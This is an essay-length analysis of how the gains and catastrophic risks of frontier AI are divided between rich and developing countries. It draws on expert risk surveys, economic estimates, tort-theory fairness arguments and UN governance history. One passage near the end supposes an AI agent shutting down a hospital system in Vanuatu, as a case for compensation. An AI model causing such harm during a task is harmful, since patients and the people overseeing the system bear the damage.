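The Panel's preliminary report found no guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in July 2026. Other researchers have asked experts for probabilities, and the answers vary widely, partly because definitions differ. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would lead to a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no additional measures. The average was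 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 16.6% for competition between developers or states (12.0% to 21.6%). These intervals show the uncertainty in the averages, and individual experts' estimates varied more widely.

Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10%, and five remained above it even if governments and companies adopted practical safety measures. The percentages can't be added because the risks overlap. The study's threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low. It counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. Much of what these experts predicted may therefore be severe disruption.

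Estimates of extinction risk are lower and cover a longer period. The study cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which specialists gave a median chance of roughly 3% that AI would cause extinction this century, while superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, gave a median of 0.38%. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5%, and more than a third gave at least 10%. In the two-state example, State B breaks even at a risk of about 2%, so it would reject the gamble if it believed the specialists and accept it if it believed the superforecasters.

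The 272 experts also judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, and developers, governments and regulators most responsible for reducing them. The study calls this a form of moral hazard, because those best placed to prevent harm are not those most likely to suffer it. Developing countries make a similar complaint, but the study compared types of people and organisations, not countries, and the vulnerable public includes Americans outside the AI industry.

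### Which risks people put first

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares how much news coverage different AI risks get around the world. It draws on 42,853 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in 27 countries across Africa, Asia, Europe, the Middle East, North America and Oceania. A language model extracted 47,731 descriptions of negative effects from these articles. Societal risks were the most common, followed by risks to legal rights, content safety and people's thinking. Existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental risks.

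This ranking combines all the countries and measures newspaper coverage rather than readers' fears. English-language papers in much of Africa and Asia probably serve a richer and better-educated audience than the local-language press. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, and the study period ended well before the incidents of 2026.

Opinion polls are more direct, but they often measure general worry about AI. The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries found that about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. General concern therefore doesn't simply rise or fall with national income. The Straits Times reported that in an Australian poll by JWS Research in August 2026, before the public knew of the Medicare breach, 44% saw AI as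 a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that rich countries' institutions define AI security around frontier models and existential risk, and so overlook more immediate dangers in the Global South. They point to imported surveillance systems that can lead to excessive policing, exclude people through biometric checks and help governments suppress dissent. Their argument is about what security policy should cover, and they did not survey the people affected to find out what they fear most. The surveillance tools they describe are not large language models, and would continue to cause harm even if companies stopped building more capable models.

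## Whether the gap between gains and risk is overstated

Most estimates of who gains from AI count the money that customers and investors pay to AI companies and their suppliers. A sceptic can object that most of a technology's value does not appear in those companies' accounts, because people use it only when it is worth more to them than it costs. If that extra value is large and reaches poor countries, State B in the two-state example gains much more relative to its risk than its 0.2% share of the gains suggests.

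### Users gain more than sellers

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the actual price. A clinic that would pay up to $50 a month for a translation tool but pays $10 has a surplus of $40. If the tool is free, the surplus is $50.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of an innovation over its life, using data on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had kept the savings from better methods, profits would have risen with productivity, but most of the savings went into lower prices. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the value at first, and he judged that competition then eroded this extra profit by around 20% a year.

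Early American evidence on AI supports the same conclusion. In August 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* about a survey that asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers they estimated a consumer surplus of about $97 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion in revenue for the main American developers.

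However, neither estimate measures how the gains divide between countries. Collis and Brynjolfsson surveyed only Americans, and many of the customers in Nordhaus's data were also American. Much of the value that innovators failed to keep therefore stayed in the United States. Nordhaus also counted only profits above a normal return on investment, so his 2.2% excludes other gains to a developer state, such as engineers' salaries, ordinary returns to shareholders and the tax on both.

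His figure is also an average over half a century, and most industries did not depend on one company for 80% or more of a vital component, as AI does. How much innovators keep also depends on their own choices. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe how Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties, and the design spread quickly around the world. An AI company could keep much more than 2.2% if it faced little competition and chose to charge as much as customers would pay.

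Money is an imperfect measure of these gains because poor people have little to spend. A tutoring service in Ghana called Rori teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a full year of learning, at a cost of about $5 per pupil. Their parents might not have been able to pay much more than $5, but the benefit to the children could be far larger. This supports the sceptic, although one successful service doesn't show what most AI products do for their users.

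### AI spreads quickly

The World Bank estimates that the steam engine reached lower-income countries about 80 years after high-income ones, electricity about 40 years after, and computers and the internet about 20 years after. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States, but within six months middle-income countries accounted for half of it.

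Businesses in some developing countries have also caught up quickly. The World Bank surveyed firms in 2026 and found that about a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States.

These figures make the spread look more even than it is. Middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's people, so half of ChatGPT's traffic was less than their share. The business survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of workers are self-employed, and nearly 90% work in firms with fewer than ten people. The World Bank's figures for internet users show a much wider gap:

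| Country income group | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025 |
|---|---|
| High | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

The figures are eighteen months old and cover only one product. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, an upper-middle-income country where many other chatbots are available, so the second row probably understates AI use. The bottom row overstates ChatGPT's reach among the whole population because many people in low-income countries are offline.

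A broader measure of AI use, based mainly on activity on Windows computers, also shows a large gap between regions. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, reports AI use of 30% in North America, 9% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 8% in South Asia.

Open-weight models could help close this gap. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. A year earlier it had put the lag at around twelve months, using a different method. If the shorter estimate still holds, a government with suitable hardware can run AI that is only a few months behind the best.

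A three-month delay hardly matters to a school, but it could matter a great deal to a bank if criminals already have the newer model. The supply of open-weight models is also uncertain because, according to the World Bank, the share of new "notable" models that are open has been falling since 2020.

Access may not make a country more productive, either. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, point out that technology can spread widely without poorer countries catching up in productivity. They estimate that a country in the lowest productivity group takes about 65 years to leave that group if its workforce's education and skills are below a certain threshold, and about 25 years if they are above it. The difference is an association, so better schools might not shorten the wait by 40 years. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that chatbot traffic measures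 how much a country gains from AI.

### Poorer countries may gain the most

A tool that supplies some of a doctor's knowledge should be worth more where there are few doctors. The World Bank argues on this basis that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. In Bangladesh, AI analysis of medical images increased the number of patients screened daily for a diabetic eye disease by nearly 40%.

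The World Bank also expects less disruption in poorer countries. In *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), it estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. The shares of jobs that the technology could make more productive are much closer, at 16.2% and 18.7%.

The "century" is best understood as the time needed to train enough skilled people, because the World Bank's growth estimates are far more modest. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises developing countries' potential growth from 4.1% to 4.9% a year, which after ten years would leave their economies about 8% larger than they would otherwise have been. In the same scenario, growth in advanced economies rises from 1.2% to 3.6%, an increase three times as large. If current trends continue, the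 Bank expects AI's productivity benefits to be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones, and it attributes about two-thirds of this gap to differences in adoption.

The IMF's figure of about 4% for Sub-Saharan Africa, which The Straits Times cited in its report on the UN debate, also needs its conditions attached. Schindler and colleagues start from a simple formula:

**Productivity gain = the sum, over all sectors, of sector weight × exposure × adoption × savings**

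Sector weight is the sector's gross output divided by the country's GDP. Exposure is the share of tasks that AI can affect, adoption is the share of firms or workers using it, and savings are the reduction in the cost of those tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sector's output equals half of GDP, AI can affect 40% of its tasks, 10% of its firms use AI, and those firms cut the cost of these tasks by 20%. AI use in the sector then adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.4%, to national productivity. If adoption rose to 30%, it would add 1.2%.

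Sub-Saharan Africa has low values for nearly all of these. About four-fifths of its jobs have little exposure to AI, and adoption is below 10%. Schindler and colleagues therefore estimate that, under current conditions, productivity would rise by only 0.2% over ten years, compared with about 1% in Europe and the Western Hemisphere. With extra investment, they estimate a 0.4% effect on Africa's GDP. In Inter Press Service's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026), three of the IMF economists called the gain "little more than a rounding error", but gave 0.2% as the effect on GDP rather than productivity.

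The 4% figure comes from a scenario in which AI spreads faster, reaches more sectors and has better infrastructure. In that scenario, productivity rises by 2.1% over the decade, about twice the European estimate. But the European estimate assumes current conditions, so the comparison doesn't show that Africa would gain more if both regions adopted AI quickly. The formula also omits gains from inventions that AI might make possible, which could be large in either region.

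Lack of electricity is a major obstacle to the better scenario. About 670 million people have no electricity, and 85% of them live in Sub-Saharan Africa. The region connects around 35 million people a year, but population growth reduces the net gain to 5 million, according to Schindler and colleagues. At that rate, connecting everyone would take more than a century. Some uses of AI need little power, such as those on a phone that a farmer can charge with a solar panel. Mobile phones spread across Africa in places that had no landlines, so weak infrastructure need not block every benefit. Unreliable power is a bigger problem for factories, hospitals and data centres, which need a steady supply.

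Language and local conditions also reduce what an imported tool is worth. Someone who can't read needs a voice service in a language they speak, and 89% of ten-year-olds in Sub-Saharan Africa could not understand a simple text in 2024. The World Bank also describes a medical tool in Nigeria that recommended too many laboratory tests because it was trained on medical practice in high-income countries. In Kenya, an AI assistant on WhatsApp advised small businesses, but only those already doing well benefited. Adapting a model costs far less than building one, but someone still has to pay for local data and check that the result works.

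One large online freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, with the steepest falls in work that AI can easily do. This is worrying for countries that sell office work abroad, but the figure comes from only one platform. The World Bank also cites studies that found AI had no measurable effect on outsourcing or might increase it by making the workers more productive.

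The evidence on jobs is mixed too. The World Bank found that ChatGPT's launch reduced demand for jobs open to automation much less in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. But in a joint study of 135 countries, the Bank and the International Labour Organization warned that disruption in developing economies could arrive before the productivity gains, according to Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs*. One likely reason is that the office workers whom AI could replace already have computers and internet access, while many of the people it could help do not.

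Whether AI is expected to help more jobs than it replaces depends heavily on how researchers classify jobs. The World Bank estimates that AI could help more than three times as many jobs in low- and middle-income countries as it could automate. Schindler and colleagues estimate that about 13% of jobs in Sub-Saharan Africa are at significant risk of replacement and almost 10% are likely to benefit. The estimates cover different regions, but that probably can't explain all of the disagreement, since African economies have relatively little of the office work that AI automates most easily.

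### Residents of developer states share the danger

The sceptic can say that the unfair bargain is between a small group of owners and everyone else, and that comparing countries hides this. Extinction would kill an American who owns no shares just as it would kill a Bangladeshi, and Federal Reserve data show that the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares and mutual funds held by households.

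Suppose the richest tenth of State A receives nine-tenths of the state's 40 units. This is extreme, because wages and public services are more evenly spread than company shares. The other residents receive 4 units and would lose 36 in a catastrophe, so they break even at a risk of 10%, far below the 50% for the state as a whole. State B's figure is still only about 2%. Most people in State A therefore have good reason to object to their companies' gamble, but they still have a better bargain than State B.

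They can also vote for a government that taxes or restrains the companies, and State B's residents cannot.

We should consider how gains are distributed inside State B as well as State A. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue that wealthy and well-connected people in the Global South will probably keep benefiting from advanced AI, while informal workers lose out. An AI system might refuse a loan to a market trader who has few digital records, and she would then have even fewer to show the next lender. She would be worse off even though AI hadn't taken her job. This is a hypothesis, and they don't measure how often it happens, but it is a reason not to assume that most people in a country receive its average gain.

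### Catastrophe may be improbable

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.38%. State B breaks even at a risk of about 2% without any user gains, so a sceptic who trusts their forecast can say that State B should accept the gamble it objects to.

Even at a 0.38% probability of catastrophe, the gains remain very unequal. State A has an expected net gain of about 39.7 units and State B of about 0.16, and State A's gain per head is roughly 60 times as large. State B would no longer have a reason to stop the technology, but it would have almost as much reason to object to how the gains are divided. The risk of disruption would also remain.

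State B also has to rely mostly on risk assessments by foreign companies and governments that gain from continuing AI development. Those assessments may be honest and correct, but State B has few ways to check them.

### Adding user gains to the two-state example

In the first version of the example, State A received 40 of the 100 units of gains and State B received 0.2. If those are sellers' gains, and users gain another 100 units spread by population, then State A, with 4% of the world's people, gains 44 units in total and State B, with 1%, gains 1.2. In a catastrophe, State A still loses 40 units and State B still loses 10. State A's break-even point rises to 44 / 84, or about 52%, and State B's rises to 1.2 / 11.2, or about 11%.

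Dividing user gains by population overstates State B's share, given the adoption figures. If the average person in State A gains five times as much from using AI as the average person in State B, State A might receive 8% of the user gains and State B 0.4%. A fivefold difference is close to the gap in ChatGPT adoption between high-income and lower-middle-income countries.

Nordhaus's estimate suggests a more radical change, in which the world's total gain stays at 100 units but sellers get only 2.2 of them, divided between states as before, and users get the other 97.8. The table shows the results.

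| Gains included | State A's break-even p | State B's break-even p | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to sellers | 50% | about 2% | about 25 |
| 100 to sellers and 100 to users, by population | about 52% | about 11% | about 5 |
| 100 to sellers and 100 to users, by use | about 55% | about 6% | about 10 |
| 2.2 to sellers and 97.8 to users, by population | about 11% | about 9% | about 1.2 |
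| 2.2 to sellers and 97.8 to users, by use | about 18% | about 4% | about 5 |

The sceptic is right that leaving out users greatly exaggerates the gap. Adding user gains equal to the sellers' gains cuts the ratio from about 25 to about 5, though State A would still accept much more risk than State B. The gap almost disappears only if sellers keep as little as Nordhaus estimated and people everywhere benefit equally. The two states then nearly agree, partly because State A becomes far more cautious. If use is uneven, the ratio returns to about 5 even when sellers keep almost nothing.

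### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful missing number is consumer surplus by country. Researchers could repeat the American survey in rich, middle-income and poor countries, in local languages, and count people who can't use AI as gaining nothing from it directly. They would need to report the results both in dollars and relative to household income, because $10 is worth much more to a poor family. AI companies could help by publishing usage, revenue and profit margins for each country.

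Researchers would need trials, not surveys, to measure whether a tool improves anyone's health or schooling, and such trials are rare. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. To measure lost work, researchers could use payroll and export records from countries such as India and the Philippines to compare firms whose services AI can replace with similar firms whose services it can't. Any losses would count against the gains to users.

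Rough answers would be enough. If users worldwide gain 100 units on top of the sellers' 100, State B breaks even at a 5% risk of catastrophe if its residents get about a third of the average user gain per person. At a 10% risk, they would need about nine-tenths of it.

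## The fairness argument, premise by premise

State B could expect to gain from frontier AI and still have a complaint about how State A treats it. A driver who speeds past a school wrongs the children even if he never hits one. The complaint about AI is easiest to test as a numbered argument:

1. Some states, through the companies they host and regulate, impose a risk of catastrophe on people in other states.
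2. Those people receive little in return.
3. Imposing a serious risk on people without a fair return is wrong unless something justifies it.
4. Nothing justifies it in this case.
5. The states that impose the risk therefore owe the others restraint, a share of the gains, or redress.

Of the three remedies in the conclusion, restraint lowers the risk, a share of the gains raises the return, and redress compensates for harm after it happens without changing the risk or the return.

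### Who imposes the risk

Companies build the models, so a government can deny that it imposes any risk. This defence is weak if the government could make the activity safer but chooses not to. The American licensing order of June 2026 showed that Washington can act quickly against an AI company. But controlling sales may be easier than controlling training, and a government is less responsible for a danger it has no legal power to reduce.

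It is also hard to say which countries count as imposing the risk. Dutch and Taiwanese companies supply essential equipment, Malaysia exports hardware, and a subscriber in Lagos adds a little to the revenue that pays for the next model. If any contribution counted, almost every country would be imposing the risk on every other. Premise 1 therefore depends on how much a country contributes, though hosting OpenAI contributes far more than buying a subscription from it.

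A defender of the developer states who argues instead that the chance of catastrophe is too small to matter needs a much laxer standard for negligible risk than is usual for chemicals or radiation. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) reports that people who propose a level below which a risk of death is negligible usually choose 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and hardly ever go above 1 in 10,000. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction this century is about 1 in 260, or 38 times the highest of those limits. Hansson is describing the limits people tend to accept, and doesn't claim that they are correct.

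The estimate could also be wrong. Someone who has checked that a revolver is empty may say she knows it is unloaded but still refuse to let anyone point it at her head and pull the trigger. Hansson thinks this is reasonable, because higher stakes are a good reason to reopen a question. A foreign government can be cautious in the same way about a developer's assurance that its model is safe, although this caution is not evidence that the risk is high.

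### Risks that people impose on each other

Lawyers have long studied a smaller version of premise 3, the question of when someone who accidentally injures another person should have to pay. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the American legal scholar George Fletcher (1972) argued that people who impose roughly equal risks on each other must put up with those risks, but that they can claim compensation when the risk that injured them was greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they impose in return.

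Two aircraft in the same sky endanger each other about equally, so after a collision neither owes the other compensation unless one of them was careless. People on the ground pose no danger to aircraft, so if a plane crashes on them, they can claim compensation even if the pilot did nothing wrong. Fletcher thought such rules express everyone's right to roughly the same degree of security from risk.

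American and Chinese AI developers are like the two aircraft, and people in Bangladesh are like the people on the ground. Fletcher adds that even careless drivers might impose reciprocal risks on one another. By analogy, two AI companies that both neglect safety might have no complaint against each other, but everyone else could still complain about both.

A rich state could reply that poor states impose risks too. A country that fails to detect a disease outbreak early, for example, endangers its neighbours and eventually the world. Such risks would reduce the imbalance, but they would have to be very large to match even a small chance of human extinction.

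This theory supports premise 3 only in part. Fletcher would compensate people after an injury but give them no right to stop the dangerous activity, because society may need some people to bear more risk than others. He also compares only the risks and ignores who benefits from them. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, argues that anyone concerned with fairness in accident law should focus more on how the burdens and benefits of risky activities are divided. That argument is closer to what developing countries say about AI.

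Someone who judges risks only by their total costs and benefits will reject premise 3. Fletcher describes this as the rival approach in accident law, under which a victim has no claim if the risk did more good than harm overall. In the two-state example at a 5% risk, the world gains on balance, so under this approach State B would have no complaint about its expected loss.

Hansson tests this approach with a gas leak at a factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means ten. Hansson argues that a rational manager could still refuse to sacrifice the repairman. Perhaps she could, but the neighbours who would die are individuals too, so the example is better evidence that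 total expected deaths leave something out than it is for any particular alternative.

### A fair share for everyone at risk

Hansson starts from the position that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, and then looks for the conditions under which this right gives way. He tries five rules in turn:

- A risk is acceptable if it produces a greater benefit for somebody. This would let one person endanger another for his own profit.
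- The benefit must go to the person at risk. This would ban nearly all driving, because most strangers' car journeys do nothing for her.
- People may also accept the same risk from one another if they all gain. This permits driving, but not trades between different risks.
- People may trade different risks if the whole system works to each person's advantage. You live near a factory whose product I use, and I live near one whose product you use.
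- The system must also give each person a fair share of the advantages.

He adds the last condition to address the case of a two-class society. The upper class lives safely, while the lower class does dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Everyone gains from this arrangement, but it is plainly unfair.

State B could be in the position of the lower class. If the superforecasters are right about the risk, it gains slightly from AI on balance, while State A gains far more. Premise 2 would then be false if "little in return" meant too little to make up for the risk, but probably true if the phrase meant less than a fair share. How far State B falls short of a fair share depends on the size of the gap between the two states' gains, including the gains to users that company revenues leave out.

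Hansson leaves open what a fair share is. It could be proportional to the risk each person bears. Since extinction would kill everyone, everyone would then get an equal share, which would give State B one unit instead of 0.2 and State A four instead of 40. Few people would go that far. Developers and investors contributed work and capital, and if they kept so little, there might be much less to divide.

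Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) make a less demanding proposal in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which considers AI that far exceeds human abilities. They imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the danger of creating it. If fairness counts at all, they argue, she should also receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They suggest a general principle of paying people for the risk itself, especially where full compensation for the harm would be impossible because the victim would be dead or the culprit could not afford it.

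Her share could be a small percentage and still be a lot of money. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could give every person $40,000 a year if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size. They present this growth as an assumption, and it is speculative. If it happened, the girl would have little to complain about materially, but the owners of the AI systems could still have far more power than she had.

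They also warn that charging innovators for every risk they create, without crediting them for the benefits to others, could discourage useful work. A vaccine company saves many people who never buy its vaccine, because they don't catch the disease from those who do. AI companies may deserve similar credit for discoveries that spread freely.

A claim to a share can also rest on human rights, not only on premise 3. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use this right in their argument from human rights, but concede that the argument seems to lose its force once people's basic needs are met. The claim based on risk still applies after that point, so it may be more useful to a middle-income country, but it fails if AI turns out not to be dangerous.

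### Two factories and a gamble

The theories are easier to compare in a simple case. Suppose a factory gives each of its 1,000 neighbours a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal illness every year. It pays each of them $1,000 a year, or $1 million in total. Since there would be about one death every ten years, it could instead pay $10 million for each death at the same average cost.

Payment after the illness would satisfy Fletcher, but that money would go to the victim's family. The annual payment gives everyone who bears the risk something while they are alive, which is why Bostrom and colleagues recommend paying for exposure when harm can't be repaired. It also satisfies Hansson if it is large enough to be a fair share of the factory's profits.

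A second factory creates the same risk and pays its neighbours nothing, but it makes a cheap medicine. Its owners say the medicine is enough compensation. This is true for a neighbour who needs the medicine and can get it, less clearly true for a healthy one, and false for one who needs it but lives too far from a clinic. People elsewhere in the country buy the medicine at the same price without living near the factory, so the neighbours bear an extra risk for no extra benefit. The system could still be fair if those distant customers lived near other factories whose products the neighbours used.

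AI companies can make the same defence, since they often sell their services at a loss. It works for a teacher in Accra who uses a cheap AI tutor every day, but not for someone with no electricity, who faces the same risk of extinction.

Suppose a third factory has a 5% chance of killing everyone on Earth, and otherwise makes its owners very rich. If it fails, nobody will be left to pay or collect compensation. Fletcher lets dangerous activities continue because compensation can stand in for the victim's equal security. That reason doesn't apply when compensation is impossible. He doesn't discuss such a case, but a supporter of his theory would probably have to demand either payment in advance or an end to the activity.

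State A can compensate State B in advance either by paying before it gambles or by promising a share of the winnings. At a 5% risk, State B has an expected loss of 0.5 units and an expected gain of 0.19 from its own small share, so it needs a transfer worth 0.31 to break even.

| When State A pays | Transfer that State B needs |
|---|---|
| Before the gamble | 0.31 units |
| Out of the winnings, if the promise is certain | 0.33 units |
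| Out of the winnings, if State A has an even chance of keeping its promise | 0.65 units |
| After losing the gamble | none is possible |

A reliable promise costs State A only slightly more than cash, because it pays out 5% less often, but a doubtful promise has to be twice as large. Doubt is reasonable because a state that gains a great deal of power from AI may be hard to hold to an earlier agreement. Early payment also has problems, because the leading developers are still losing money and State B would get little use out of money that arrived a month before the catastrophe.

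### Whether payment makes the risk acceptable

On Hansson's view, payment can make a risk acceptable as well as fairer. The transfer would meet his condition if it gave each person in State B a fair share of a system that worked to their advantage. This is possible only if the risk is below the world's break-even level, which is about 9% in the two-state example.

The gamble could still be wrong for two reasons. First, if the factory could remove most of the danger with a $500 filter, paying the neighbours would not excuse it from buying one. The same applies to an AI company that shares its profits but skips an inexpensive safety test. Second, a payment that satisfies most people may not compensate someone who would not risk her children's lives at any price.

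State B's agreement to a small payment is weak evidence that the payment is fair. Poor people often accept less money for the same danger because they need the money more. A factory that paid its neighbours the smallest sum they would each accept would pay the poorest least, although their lives are worth as much as anyone's.

Payment seems to make an extinction risk acceptable only when the risk is low, the developer has taken the precautions it reasonably can, and the share is generous enough not to exploit poverty. If any of these conditions is missing, payment makes the gamble fairer, but State A still shouldn't take it.

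### Races and excuses

Developers often say that they can't slow down because a rival would overtake them. Fletcher recounts a case in which a taxi driver jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman, with pedestrians nearby. The court excused him because nobody could fairly expect him to stay. Such an excuse concerns the driver's situation and does not justify the risk. In Fletcher's view, the victims still have a right to compensation in principle, even if they can't collect it from the driver.

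This excuse fits AI companies poorly because they chose to enter the race. They also can't claim ignorance, since Amodei and Altman described the dangers to the Security Council. Governments have a somewhat better case because they can't choose to have no rivals, but they can still negotiate with the rivals they have.

Someone who takes a fully justified risk can still owe something to the people who bear it. In 1910 the Minnesota Supreme Court considered a captain who had kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm. The court agreed that he was right to stay, since leaving would have been foolhardy, but the ship's owners still had to pay $500 for the damage to the dock. So even if the United States is right to let its companies build frontier AI, it may owe something to the people whose safety it risks by doing so.

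### The cost of stopping

Premise 4 has a stronger challenger in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building such AI to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If AI succeeds, rejuvenation medicine raises this to 1,400 years. Launching AI with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy if:

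**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. If he is right, many people in State B should want State A to launch sooner.

The 97% depends on everyone getting the medicine. If a person in State B has only a 10% chance of getting it and otherwise lives the usual 40 years, her life expectancy after a successful launch is 176 years, and the highest risk worth taking falls to 77%. That risk falls to 25% with a 1% chance of treatment, to about 3% with a 0.1% chance, and to zero with no chance. The model therefore makes premise 2 more important. It assumes the universal benefit that Bostrom and colleagues earlier argued for on grounds of fairness.

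The simple model also compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom allows a delay in which researchers make AI safer, the best choice is often to wait for months or a few years, unless the initial risk is low. Many of these results are compatible with a demand for temporary restraint. He also leaves out future generations.

Even someone with more to gain than most may reject the gamble. Haggstrom is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from an early launch than most of the world's population. Yet in *full speed ahead* he calls the case for racing ahead "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

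Building AI also differs morally from declining to build it, because a company that builds it exposes people to a new danger, while one that declines does not cause the heart disease that AI might cure. But a government that demands a worldwide halt is asking sick people in other countries to give up a possible cure, and it owes them a better reason than its own small share of the profits.

### People behind the states

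The argument does not depend on the idea that one state wrongs another in this way, which may seem odd because states do not die of engineered diseases or enjoy longer lives. The girl in Azerbaijan has a claim as a person, and Hansson's right belongs to each individual. Her government can present the claim for her, just as a parent can sue on behalf of a child.

This affects what would answer the argument. If State A paid State B's treasury and officials kept the money, the girl would still bear the risk and get nothing in return. A smaller transfer that reached her as medicine or cash would do more to answer the argument.

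Poor people in rich countries, such as an American cashier with no shares, are also exposed to the risk, so they too are owed a fair return. This doesn't weaken the girl's claim. It would be fairer to fund a transfer by charging those who own and profit from the AI companies than by taxing the cashier's wages, which would take money from one person at risk to compensate another.

### Restraint, a share or redress

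Even if all four premises are true, the remedy depends on the kind of harm. Redress is impossible after extinction, so the only remedies are restraint and, if the risk is low enough, sharing the gains.

Redress suits disruption much better. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital system in Vanuatu, the hospital will still exist afterwards, and someone can work out what the repairs cost and who should pay. Fletcher's theory fits this case because Vanuatu's hospitals pose no comparable danger to an AI company in California. If nobody could have known how to prevent the failure, the company might have an excuse. Fletcher suggests that people injured by one-sided risks could then have a priority claim on social insurance. A common fund could do the same for countries.

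## Developing countries in United Nations AI governance, 2023–2026

Restraint, a share of the gains and redress would all need the agreement of the states that host the AI companies. Developing countries have sought that agreement mostly at the United Nations, where each of the 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. How much progress they have made depends on whether it is measured by presence, influence or the power to block. A state is present if it has a seat, has influence if its requests change the wording of a text, and can block if the others can't decide without it.

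Developing countries can outvote all other states in the UN General Assembly, where the G77 has 134 members, but Assembly resolutions on AI are only recommendations. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. Its resolutions need nine votes out of 15 and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. China and the United States, which host nearly all the frontier AI developers, can therefore each stop the Council from restricting those developers.

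The table lists the main votes and agreements on AI in the Assembly and its committees.

| Date | Text | Who proposed or negotiated it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI for development | United States | adopted without a vote |
| July 2024 | Helping countries build AI capacity | China | adopted without a vote |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | all members, led by Sweden and Zambia | adopted without a vote |
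| November 2024 | Amendment restoring wording from the Compact | United States | rejected in committee, 57–107 |
| August 2025 | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | all members, led by Costa Rica and Spain | adopted without a vote |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's 40 members | UN secretary-general | approved, 117–2 |
| November 2026 | Support for the Panel and Dialogue | Russia | approved in committee, 79–57 |

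### A seat in the room

In July 2023, under a British presidency, the Security Council held what the UN described as its first formal meeting on AI. Its elected members included Brazil, Ecuador, Gabon, Ghana, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates. The two outside experts who briefed the Council came from Anthropic and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Governments gave speeches but adopted nothing, so these six countries had no decision to influence.

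In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI. According to CNews, a Russian technology site, it had 39 members and made seven recommendations in September 2024. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, examined seven AI agreements made outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI safety summit. In a widely quoted count, it found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of the agreements and only seven countries had joined them all.

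The figure of seven is weak evidence of exclusion because one of the agreements was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich countries, so hardly any other country could have joined them all. The figure of 118 is better evidence, but it measures only whether countries took part. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but signing gave them no control over any frontier model.

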